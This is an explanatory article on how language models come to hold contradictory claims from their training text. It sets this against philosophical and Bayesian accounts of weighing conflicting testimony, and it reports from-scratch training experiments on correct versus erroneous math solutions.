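# How language models resolve conflicting sources learned during training

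## How a model comes to hold contradictory claims

A large language model learns to generate text by predicting what comes next in a very large collection of documents, much of it from the web, and those documents contradict each other. A newspaper gets a date wrong and other sites copy the error. A company changes its chief executive, and thousands of older pages still name the previous one. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of contradictory data in language research, cites a finding that Google returns conflicting evidence for 25% of unambiguous factual questions.

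A language model's training data contains both sides of many disputes, and the model still has to produce some answer when a user asks about one of them. Researchers study which claim the model gives, why, and whether a careful reader of the same documents would have chosen it.

### Next-token training

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs again, as Keeling and Street (2024) describe in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. After "Who directed Fight Club?", it may draw "David" and then "Fincher".

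The probabilities depend on the model's weights, adjustable numbers that run to hundreds of billions in large models. During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next in a document, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It measures error with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability nears zero.

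A model's weights must somehow carry the information needed to predict what follows "Paris is the capital of", even though no step in this training procedure explicitly stores facts. Learned knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. Researchers also call it parametric knowledge or memory. The context is the text a model receives when someone asks it a question, including any documents a search tool has fetched.

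Training happens in stages. Pretraining on the large corpus produces a base model. Fine-tuning is any later training on a smaller dataset. Post-training refers to the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT. It often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs, a second model is trained to predict those ratings, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings.

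### Why the loss favours frequency matching

Suppose that four documents mention the opening of a town museum, all with the words "The museum opened in". Three continue with 1912 and one with 1913. Treat the year as a single token, let *q* be the probability that the model gives to 1912, and let the remainder go to 1913. The average loss over the four documents is

L(*q*) = −0.75 ln *q* − 0.25 ln(1 − *q*)

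The slope of this curve is −0.75/*q* + 0.25/(1 − *q*), which is zero at *q* = 0.75. The loss there is 0.562, compared with 0.693 for an even split, 0.655 for a probability of 0.9 for 1912, and 1.159 for 0.99. Moving closer to certainty lowers the loss a little on the three documents that say 1912 but raises it a great deal on the one that says 1913. The best prediction is therefore 0.75 for 1912 and 0.25 for 1913, the proportions in the text. Giving each answer the probability with which it appears in the training text is called frequency matching.

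The result does not depend on the numbers chosen. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) groups a training set by its distinct openings and lists the tokens that follow each one, with their frequencies. "She is excellent at her role as a", for example, might precede "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". The cross-entropy loss is then the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of the frequencies, which is fixed by the data (0.562 for the museum). Training can reduce only the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the model's probabilities and the frequencies and is zero only when the two are equal.

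This describes the minimum, which a real network may not reach. Most long passages in a real corpus also occur only once, so the network has to generalize from similar passages, and the formula doesn't specify how. Frequency matching is best treated as a baseline, as Krestnikov (2026) does in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. In that paper's main experiments, each math problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would split probability equally between the correct solution and all possible wrong ones combined, so only a departure from an equal split could count as a preference.

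Wording also matters, because the frequency of each year can differ from one opening to another. Suppose the three documents with 1912 all begin "According to the town register, the museum opened in", while the one with 1913 is a forum post that begins "Pretty sure the museum opened in". The loss is then lowest when the model predicts 1912 with near certainty after the first opening and 1913 with near certainty after the second. Such a model holds both claims, and the loss does not penalize the contradiction. The loss on these four documents also doesn't determine how the model will answer a user who asks "What year did the museum open?", because none of them contains that wording. The answer depends on how the network generalizes from the passages it has seen, which can only be determined by experiment.

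The method used to choose each token also affects the answer. If a model gives 1912 a probability of 0.75 and another year 0.25, sampling in proportion to those probabilities produces 1912 about three times in four. Many systems and most tests instead choose the most likely token every time, so the model always answers 1912, even though a quarter of the documents give the other year.

### A frequency is not a credence

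A credence is a degree of confidence that something is true. The museum model's 0.75 is instead a prediction about how a document with that wording will continue. It would be 0.75 whether the three documents came from three separate archives or one mistaken press release, but under the next section's rules for weighing reports, those cases call for very different credences.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model as an approximation of the distribution of its training text and notes that the model may replicate errors in that text. The paper defines calibration as agreement between the model's probabilities and the training distribution, so a model can be perfectly calibrated even if its training text is full of mistakes.

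In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a pretrained model's internal states are not beliefs, even if they represent the world. A belief is defective if it is false. They argue that these states are defective only if they do a poor job of helping the model predict text, and a false but simpler picture of the world might help more than an accurate one. When human raters reward truthful answers, however, they argue that truth becomes part of what the states are for, and the states can become beliefs.

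The argument is persuasive about pretraining, but its second half depends on what post-training rewards, and a rater who doesn't know when the museum opened can reward only what sounds right. Benchmark grading adds another distortion. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use binary grading, with no credit for "I don't know". Under binary grading, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that gives 1912 a probability of 0.75 and another year 0.25 scores best by stating 1912 without qualification, and gains nothing by mentioning that its sources disagree.

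### Three kinds of conflict

The standard classification comes from Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, who sort conflicts by where the two claims sit.

A context-memory conflict is a contradiction between the context and the model's learned knowledge. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, create one by telling a model that the capital of Poland is London and then asking for the capital of Poland. In practice, the cause is often that the model's knowledge is out of date, as when a retrieved page names a company's new chief executive but the model learned the name of the previous one.

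In an inter-context conflict, two passages in the same context contradict each other. Liu and Roth give the example of a search for George Washington's occupation, which may return one passage about the first American president and another about a jazz trombonist born in 1907. The passages seem to contradict each other, but both are true because they concern different men. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) divides inter-context conflicts into six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. Several of these can occur when every passage is true, so choosing one passage over the other is not always the right response.

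An intra-memory conflict is a conflict within a model's learned knowledge, usually caused by contradictory training text. For example, a model may answer 1912 when a user asks "When did the museum open?" but 1913 when the user asks "What was the museum's opening year?" Xu and colleagues define the conflict by this inconsistency, and cite a rate of 13% for GPT-4, a 2023 model, on reworded commonsense questions. They also list other causes of inconsistency, including random token sampling and technical edits to a model's weights. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, instead defines intra-memory conflict by its cause, contradictory representations of a fact in the training data. That definition is more useful for studying how conflicting sources affect what a model learns, but it makes the conflict harder to observe.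 Intra-memory conflict is the least studied of the three types of knowledge conflict, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies of it, compared with numerous studies of context-memory conflict.

Training texts can contradict each other even when none contains an error. Augenstein distinguishes static facts, which have one answer, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on viewpoint. Temporal facts are difficult for a model that relies on how often a claim appears, because people have had more time to write documents containing the outdated claim.

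### Measuring which claim won

The most direct measure compares the probabilities a model assigns to rival strings. A researcher gives the model "The museum opened in" and checks the probabilities of 1912 and 1913, multiplying the token probabilities when an answer has more than one token. This detects a minority claim that would never appear in an ordinary answer. But it measures the probability of one wording, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. Shorter strings also tend to get higher probabilities. Krestnikov found that an apparent slight preference for false solutions arose largely because they were 0.58 tokens shorter on average. Comparing one correct string with one false string has another flaw, discussed with the experiments that train models from scratch.

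The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on planted falsehoods and found that phrasing alone could change the rate of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points. One such swing, in Qwen3-14B, came from replacing a plain question with the opening words "Of course, the capital of" and having the model complete the sentence. A result from a single wording is therefore weak evidence of which claim a model favours in general.

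Free-form answers are closer to what users see. Fouilhé and colleagues let each model write up to ten tokens, then searched the output for the true capital and the planted one. The results correlated highly with those from string probabilities. Because a single answer doesn't show the model's second most likely answer, some researchers ask the same question many times. If the model answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 trials, they infer a confidence of about 95%. Augenstein reports work with semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning rather than just in wording.

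A model may give varied answers because it doesn't know the fact. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a training corpus appear exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the corpus contains no false birthdays. A model that doesn't know a fact can also appear to be following the context over its memory. Fouilhé and colleagues asked models who wrote certain books, with no false author planted in the prompt. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the true authors. When the same models failed to name the true author after reading a false one, their failure was therefore no evidence that the context had overridden a memory. A test of conflict between context and memory needs to check first that the model can recall the fact without the false claim in the prompt.

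Multiple-choice tests list the rival claims as options A, B, C and so on, and many older studies took the model's answer to be the option letter with the highest probability as the first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) attributes this practice to early base models, which followed instructions so poorly that their written replies were hard to interpret. The method can fail badly with assistants. In *My Answer is C* (2024), the first-token choice of Llama2-7b-Chat differed from its written answer in 51.4% of cases, and scoring by first token lowered its measured accuracy from 41.0% to 34.9%. Larger models tended to show less of this mismatch. Even when scored well, a multiple-choice test shows the model every rival claim, so it measures recognition more than recall. It also usually has no option for "the sources disagree".

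All of these methods test the disputed claim directly. A stricter test uses a question whose answer depends on the claim, such as how old the museum was in 1950. A model that has internalized a training statement treats it as true when answering related questions, while one that has only memorized the sentence may not. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of facts that researchers deliberately implant in models, assesses belief by generality, robustness and internal representations. Some of the implanting methods produced shallow changes that did not hold up under scrutiny, which a direct question alone could have missed. Related questions can also mislead, because a model may get the age wrong through bad arithmetic or get it right because a training document stated it.

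Researchers also measure a model's confidence by asking for it directly or by reading the probability the model assigns to "True" after a statement. Keeling and Street argue that it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences, or degrees of belief. They add that even if models do, existing techniques may fail to track them. For example, a model can report 75% confidence because it is imitating how cautious people write.

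Here, a model "believes" a claim to the extent that it favours it over competing claims across different wordings of a question and uses it to answer related questions. A model "trusts" one source more than another if, other things being equal, its answers more often follow the first source's claims. Neither word implies a conscious state or a good reason for the belief or trust.

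## How conflicting testimony ought to be weighed

A reader who finds two different dates for a museum's opening cannot go back to observe it and must rely on testimony, the philosophers' word for what other people say or write. Probability theory gives a rule for combining reports, provided the reader knows how reliable each one is and how they are connected. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about where that knowledge could come from.

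### The rule for two rival answers

Let exactly two answers be possible: A, that the museum opened in 1912, and B, that it opened in 1913. The reliability of a source, written *r*, is the probability that its report is correct, and for simplicity it is the same whichever answer is true. If A is true, the source reports A with probability *r*. If B is true, it reports A only by mistake, with probability 1 − *r*. By Bayes' theorem, a report of A multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two probabilities:

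P(A | report) / P(B | report) = P(A) / P(B) × *r* / (1 − *r*)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of A are ln[P(A)/P(B)]. A report of A from a source with reliability *r* adds ln[*r*/(1 − *r*)] to them, and a report of B subtracts the same amount. This amount is 0.41 for a reliability of 0.6, 2.20 for 0.9, and 4.60 for 0.99. It is zero at 0.5, where the source is no better than chance. Below 0.5 it is negative, so the report counts against the answer it gives.

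Contributions from several reports can be summed if the reports are independent, meaning that, given the truth, an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. TheKEY phrase "given the truth" is needed because reliable sources often agree just by being right. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two students who each get five-sixths of the questions right must give the same answer to at least two-thirds of them, even if neither copies.

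Suppose the town register (*r* = 0.9) gives 1912, four forum posts (*r* = 0.6 each) give 1913, and there is no prior reason to favour either year. If the posts are independent, the log-odds of 1912 are 2.20 − 4 × 0.41, or about 0.58, which is equivalent to odds of 16 to 9. If three of the posters copied the fourth without checking, the four posts count as only one report, and the odds are 6 to 1.

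| How the reader treats the five documents | Probability of 1912 |
|---|---|
| Four independent posts against the register | 0.64 |
| One post and three copies against the register | 0.86 |
| Frequency matching | 0.20 |

Frequency matching gives 1912 a probability of 0.20 whether or not anyone copied, because one document in five has that year. Under the Bayesian rule, six independent posts would be enough to make 1913 the more likely year, but no number of copies would.

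The restriction to two answers affects the result more than it may seem to, because real mistakes about dates can scatter across many years. If ten wrong years were equally likely, a post with *r* = 0.6 would give any particular wrong year with a probability of only 0.04. Four independent posts that all give 1913 would then be very unlikely to be four separate mistakes, and the probability of 1912 would fall below 0.2%, even with the register supporting it. If the posts are copies, 1912 is still six times as likely as 1913. Agreement between independent sources is therefore strong evidence when their errors would otherwise scatter. It is much weaker evidence when the sources may share a coherent error, a false answer produced by one consistent rule, as when every careless visitor takes the date on the foundation stone for the date of opening.

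### What numbers are worth

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each member of a group votes for one of two answers and is right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then rises towards 1 as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). For *p* = 0.6, it is 0.60 with one voter, 0.65 with three, 0.68 with five and about 0.98 with 101. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) likens the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

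Voters who never communicate can still fail the independence condition, because they may share misleading evidence or a faulty method. Theorists can restore independence by holding such common causes fixed, for example by considering only cases with the same evidence. But when that evidence is misleading, such as a convincing liar's testimony, the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the competence condition. Dietrich (2008) concluded that no notion of probability justifies both conditions at once.

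A later version of the theorem allows for misleading evidence. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off at the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If everyone relies on the same mistaken press release, adding more people does not correct the error.

Condorcet's theorem also assumes equal competence. In the museum example, a simple majority vote among the register and the four posts would be right 79% of the time, even if the posts were independent, while the register alone is right 90% of the time. Weighting each vote by ln[*r*/(1 − *r*)] avoids this loss of accuracy, because the four posts together cannot outweigh the register.

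Most real sources are neither independent nor exact copies. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the cost of partial dependence for numerical estimates. Take *k* sources whose errors follow a normal distribution with a common variance σ² and a correlation ρ between any two of them. The variance of their average is σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]/*k*. An average of *n* independent estimates has a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent estimates the *k* dependent ones are worth:

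*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, four estimates are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and no number is equivalent to more than 2. The limit is 1/ρ, so even with a correlation of 0.1, no number of sources is equivalent to more than ten independent ones. Clemen and Winkler describe such upper bounds as "remarkably low". Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) restate the formula in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* and note that it depends on normal errors with a common variance. Reports that name one of two answers need a separate calculation, but there too the first few reports from a connected group supply most of the group's information.

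### Does a follower's opinion count?

Philosophers have studied the same problem in the case of a novice who has to choose between experts. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) examines whether a novice who hears two experts contradict each other should believe the one whom more of the other experts agree with.

Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a hypothesis H. The weight of their joint opinion is a product of two fractions:

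P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not-H) × P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not-H)

If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the right-hand fraction are 1, so the fraction equals 1 and has no effect. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the percentage is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A guru's disciples therefore add no evidence to the guru's word, however many there are, and a rumour is no more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four simply passed it on. It follows that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group. Goldman would not advise a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

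David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general and that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady thinks this matters for rumours too. Jennifer Lackey (2013) went further and rejected the received view that a completely dependent opinion has no weight. On Barnett's account, Lackey distinguishes followers who merely parrot a source from those who use judgement in relying on it. A student who copies a neighbour's exam answer may first have checked the working, or at least considered whether the neighbour is good at logic. Either would give an onlooker some extra reason to trust the shared answer. A follower who merely parrots the source adds no such reason, but Lackey attributes this to the follower's irrationality and so sees no need for a special principle about dependence.

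Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational. Two methods for telling the sex of a chicken are each 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn uses one and judges a chicken female, while millions of people use the other and judge it male. An onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions were certain to agree with each other, even though none of them copied anyone and they may all have discovered the method separately. Barnett therefore calls one opinion completely dependent on another if an onlooker, before hearing either, could be certain of the first given the second.

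This definition accounts for much of what Lackey noticed. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad copies her answers but corrects half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer. Their agreement raises the probability that the answer is right from 0.83 to 0.91. If Chad answered independently and was also right five times in six, their agreement would raise it to 0.96. If Chad instead copies Beth only after judging her trustworthy, the useful evidence is that judgement, and an onlooker who already knows of it learns nothing more from the copied answer.

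Much of the dispute, then, is about what counts as dependence. The right-hand fraction in Goldman's formula exceeds 1 for Lackey's careful followers, because they would have been less likely to go along with a false claim than a true one. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate, illustrate partial dependence with two experts who accept a claim after separately reading the same new book. Each opinion adds some support, since each expert also drew on their own training in judging the book. Automatic reposting of a forum message involves no such judgment. To weigh a report, a reader therefore needs to know the chain of copying or relaying that leads back to an original observation, and to have some idea of whether anyone along the chain would have stopped a mistake.

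Often the origin of a report is unknown. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may then treat one expert's opinion as irrelevant to whether another holds it, and so may count the experts on each side until evidence of dependence turns up. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field so often take their views from the same third party. Goldman's answer is better for web text, since sites routinely copy each other and seldom say so. Extra reports of unknown origin should therefore get less than full weight, but still some, because treating every repeated claim as a single report would discard real confirmation.

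Dependence between sources can also make their agreement more valuable. Barnett describes two students with complementary skills who almost never make mistakes in the same area. When they agree, they are more likely to be right than two independent students of equal ability. A museum's critics and its publicity department might likewise tend to make different mistakes, so a date that both accept is more likely to be right than one that two publicity departments accept.

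### Trust without a track record

All of these calculations take reliability as given. David Hume thought that a hearer has to judge it from experience, though he also wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert, 2018, *Testimony*). His followers, called reductionists, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker only with positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Thomas Reid, by contrast, held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them and to sense when a speaker is untrustworthy, so a hearer may believe a report unless there is reason to doubt it.

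C. A. J. Coady (not the David Coady of the debate about experts) defended Reid's side in 1992. *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony* (O’Brien, 2020) explains that Coady reads Hume as a global reductionist, someone who demands evidence that testimony in general is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out Coady's objection that such evidence would be circular. A hearer who asks Bill whether Alice tells the truth must then ask Carly about Bill, and the chain eventually returns to Alice or never ends. And no one has time to personally check enough claims about history, medicine and biology to establish how often testimony in general is true.

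Elizabeth Fricker objects to using the general rate. Testimony about quantum mechanics has little in common with testimony about one's own taste in music, and friends who are excellent sources on the music they like may be poor ones on politics. A local reductionist therefore asks for evidence about the particular speaker on the particular kind of subject. A hearer can get such evidence without circularity, for example by visiting a friend who claims to have a new puppy and seeing the puppy. This requirement still looks too strict in some cases. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, and a three-year-old seems entitled to believe a parent, though neither has much of a track record to go on.

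Reid's view has the opposite problem, because it appears to justify believing an anonymous blogger on any website as long as the reader knows nothing against the blogger. In terms of the Bayesian rule, the two sides disagree about the starting value of *r* for an unknown source. Hume would keep it at 0.5 until experience changes it, while Reid would start it higher. This comparison is rough, since these philosophers discuss justified belief and not degrees of confidence.

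A small difference in the starting value has a large effect when there are many reports. At *r* = 0.55, eleven independent strangers outweigh the town register. Goldman points out that if every opinion deserves some credence by default, each new person on one side adds weight to that side, and the novice seems driven to agree with the larger camp. Default trust is therefore reasonable only alongside a check on independence, because otherwise anyone could outweigh the register by publishing the same claim eleven times.

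On one view, defended by Linda Zagzebski, an authority's word replaces a layperson's other reasons for or against a claim instead of being weighed against them, so if the register counts as an authority, the posts should get no weight. Critics reply that this would justify a churchgoer in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who says that women are inherently inferior to men. They prefer to treat an authority's testimony as a very strong reason that is added to the rest. The Bayesian rule fits the critics' view, since it lets a good source outweigh many poor ones but also lets enough contrary evidence outweigh the good source.

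Philosophers also disagree about whether a hearer's entitlement to believe a speaker depends on facts the hearer cannot know. Suppose Rebecca reports heavy traffic on one motorway and Umar reports clear roads on another. Rebecca is reliable and Umar isn't, but the hearer has no way to tell them apart. Some theories imply that the hearer is justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar. Opponents of these theories find this implausible, and they are surely right when it comes to judging a reader's performance. It is fair to expect a reader to weigh two sources differently only if the reader had some evidence that they differed in reliability.

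Goldman lists five places where a novice might find such evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and past record. Interests are often the easiest to discover. Goldman cites an analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Past record may be the best evidence, and novices can check it more often than one would expect. For example, only an astronomer can predict an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the prediction was right.

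### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Statisticians can grade sources even when nobody knows the right answers. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an influential method for estimating how often clinicians err when the patient's true condition is unknown. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's. It scores each source against those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the sources that scored well, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Computer scientists who apply similar methods to conflicting websites and databases call the task truth discovery.

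In a simplified case, the reliability of sources can be calculated from how often they agree, without checking any answers. Suppose three independent sources answer many yes-or-no questions, and a source that is right with probability *r* has an advantage of *d* = 2*r* − 1 over a coin toss. If two sources agree on a share *a* of the questions, then 2*a* − 1 equals the product of their advantages. The three pairs give three equations for three unknowns. For example, suppose a register agrees with one forum on 58% of questions and with another on 66%, while the forums agree with each other on 54%. The three products are 0.16, 0.32 and 0.08. The register's advantage is the square root of 0.16 × 0.32 / 0.08, which is 0.8, so its reliability is 0.9. The forums' reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7.

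The same agreement rates would arise if all three sources were wrong as often as these are right, so the method has to assume that sources are mostly better than chance. It also assumes that sources are independent, which is more dangerous. If the two forums were replaced by a pair that both repeat one stream of posts, right 60% of the time, they would agree with each other on every question, and each would agree with the register on 58%. The same equations would then give the forums a reliability of 1, although they are right only 60% of the time, and the register a reliability of 0.58, well below its true reliability.

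This method is a numerical version of C. A. J. Coady's circle. It scores sources by how well they agree with the accepted answers, and it takes the accepted answers from the sources with the highest scores. When a majority of sources coordinate on false answers, they score highly and their answers become entrenched, while dissenting sources that are correct lose weight.

A program can look for copying directly. Shao and colleagues mention work in data integration that infers dependence between sources from their data and weights their votes accordingly. Xin Luna Dong and colleagues based such a method on shared mistakes. Two accurate sites will agree on many true answers whether or not one copies the other, so sharing an unusual false answer is much stronger evidence of copying. If two independent sites are each wrong 10% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly over ten wrong answers, they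 should give the same wrong answer on about one question in a thousand. Five shared mistakes in a hundred questions would point strongly to copying or a common origin.

But the program can't count shared mistakes until it has identified which answers are wrong. If it has already accepted a false claim that was copied, the copiers appear to share a correct answer. When a question has only two possible answers, shared mistakes are also too common to be good evidence of copying. To identify mistakes independently, the program needs outside information, such as a set of answers that someone has checked directly or records of who copied whom. The direct checks serve the same purpose as the visit to the friend's puppy in the local reductionist's argument.

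Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann study how much a hearer can learn from agreement alone when witnesses are independent. In their model, each witness is either fully reliable or picks at random, and the hearer does not know which. In a line-up of ten equally likely suspects, each witness might have an even chance of being reliable. When one witness picks suspect seven, the probability that seven is guilty rises from 0.10 to 0.55, while the probability that the witness is reliable stays at 0.50. When a second witness independently picks seven, the probability of guilt rises to 0.93 and the probability that each witness is reliable rises to 0.85. The hearer has learned about the witnesses' reliability from their agreement, without a track record for either. If the second witness had only repeated the first's answer, the probabilities would have stayed at 0.55 and 0.50. Agreement can therefore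 supply part of the evidence Hume demands, but only if the hearer has other grounds for believing that the witnesses did not confer.

### Requirements that a test can check

Despite their disagreements, these theories support four requirements for a reader who has some evidence about where claims come from. Researchers can test each requirement by changing one feature of the documents and keeping the rest fixed.

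1. Reliability: a claim should gain weight when a source with a better record makes it. A reader who treats the register and a forum post alike fails, and so does one who would follow the register against any number of independent posts.
2. Independence: a verbatim copy should leave the reader's confidence unchanged, an independent report should move it by the full amount, and a partly dependent report should usually fall in between. In the museum example, learning that four posts are copies of one should raise the probability of 1912 from 0.64 to 0.86.
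3. Subject-specific trust: a good record should count only for subjects on which it is informative. A railway site with accurate timetables has earned little trust about museums.
4. Reported uncertainty: the reader should state a confidence that matches the evidence and mention a serious disagreement. Probabilities of 0.64 and 0.86 both favour 1912, so a test that records only the winning answer cannot tell them apart. Over many questions, answers given with 64% confidence should be right about 64% of the time.

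## Experiments that train models from scratch on right and wrong answers

True claims on the web usually differ from false ones in several ways. They tend to be more common, and careful publishers are more likely to print them, so when a model trained on web text gives the right answer, it is hard to tell which difference was responsible. Training a new model on artificial text lets researchers control each difference separately or remove them all.

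*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* documents more than 500 training runs. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on problems with two solutions, one correct and one incorrect. Nothing in the main training texts marks which solution is correct, so a model that favours the correct solutions must be responding to something in the solutions themselves.

### Random and coherent errors

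A program generates the problems, in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving or differentiation, and a step-by-step solution in English for each. It then produces the wrong solutions in one of two ways.

The program makes random errors by inserting one plausible mistake, such as a wrong sign or coefficient, at a random step, so the mistake in one problem can't be predicted from the mistake in another. It makes coherent errors by applying the same false rule to every problem of a given type. One such rule replaces *a* × *b* with *a* × (*b* − 1), so that 10 × 5 is 40 and 7 × 3 is 14. Another leaves a term's sign unchanged when the term moves across the equals sign.

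Krestnikov trained models of 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters (weights), built like OpenAI's GPT-2, and later added larger ones, up to 3.08 billion. Most of them processed text one character at a time.

### Why comparing pairs misleads

The usual measure is pair accuracy, the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one. When the errors are random, 50% is not the chance level.

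Suppose half of all solutions to a problem are correct, the rest each contain one of *N* equally likely mistakes, and the model cannot predict which mistake will occur. A model that only matches these frequencies would give a probability of 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.5/*N* to each wrong one. With eight possible mistakes, each wrong solution would get 0.0625, so the model would score 100% on pair accuracy even though it gave correct and wrong solutions the same total probability. With a coherent error, *N* is 1, so both solutions would get 0.5 and chance accuracy would be 50%. Pair accuracy would therefore differ greatly between random and coherent errors even in a model with no preference for correct solutions in either case.

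Krestnikov's correction is to compare the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones together:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrong*ₙ*)]

Frequency matching now gives 0.5 for any *N*. The calculation requires a complete list of wrong solutions, which is available here because a program generated them.

### The preference that remains

In the 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0%. The same models scored 77.6% and 87.4% (ordinary pair accuracy) on two measures that don't correct for the splitting of probability among errors, so these measures overstate the excess above 50% by a factor of three to four. With a coherent error, the correct solution's share was 48.8%, slightly below an even split, partly because of the shorter wrong solutions mentioned earlier.

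A careful reader of the random-error text could do much better than 59%, because half of the solutions follow one set of rules across thousands of problems, while the other half break those rules in unrelated ways. When errors are unrelated, such consistency is strong evidence that the shared rules are correct. In the coherent text, the same reader would have little basis for choosing, because both halves follow predictable rules and are equally common. An even split is then reasonable, and would be a failure only if the text contained other evidence against the false rule.

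The models' own written solutions show a similar contrast. After training on random errors, the 86-million-parameter models correctly solved 79.5% of differentiation problems, 70.4% of factoring problems and 61.0% of equations, compared with 56.5%, 38.3% and 45.7% after training on coherent errors. Neither group could do multi-step arithmetic, which requires carrying digits accurately.

Krestnikov considers the preference established at 86 million parameters on two corpora, but not in smaller models. Pair accuracy exceeded the share by 53.1, 52.5 and 45.1 percentage points at the three smaller sizes, which implies shares of roughly 12%, 22% and 36%. These low shares are poor evidence that small models prefer errors, because a weak model spreads some probability over every string that looks like a solution, and most of it goes to wrong solutions since there are many more of them. This effect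 lowers the share, so it can't explain a result above 50%, and it may hide part of the preference at 86 million parameters. The preference also appeared in models of 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters, although these had processed less than half of their training text.

Krestnikov then increased the number of random errors, giving each problem two or four different wrong solutions for every correct one. The table shows the results for two training runs at 86 million parameters.

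| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share under frequency matching | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The first row is lower than 59.0% because this test used a less strictly filtered set of problems. The correct solution's probability falls as the number of wrong solutions grows, but less than its frequency would predict. When it accounts for a fifth of the solutions, it still receives more than a third of the probability. When Krestnikov uses only problems whose correct and wrong solutions have similar lengths, the correct solution's probability still exceeds its frequency, by 7.3, 7.6 and 11.4 percentage points.

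### The compression hypothesis

Krestnikov's proposed explanation starts from the link between prediction and data compression. A program can use a model's predictions to compress text, storing a string to which the model gives probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits. Lowering the cross-entropy loss is therefore the same as shortening the compressed text. Under the minimum description length principle, the best account of some data is the one that minimizes the combined length of the rules and the data encoded with them.

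A short set of rules accounts for the correct mathematics, which makes up half the training text. Random errors follow no rule, so if there are eight equally likely mistakes, specifying which one occurred takes three bits every time, unless the model memorizes each case. A coherent false rule takes no extra bits once the model has learned it. On this hypothesis, training favours correct answers when the alternatives are harder to compress, and being true gives an answer no advantage in itself.

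The three bits reflect the same splitting of probability among different errors that makes the pairwise test misleading. This splitting explains why each particular error is improbable, but not why errors as a group receive less than half of the probability at 86 million parameters. One possible reason is that a network with limited capacity learns the correct rules but cannot memorize every exception, so it applies the rules to some problems for which the training data also contained a mistake.

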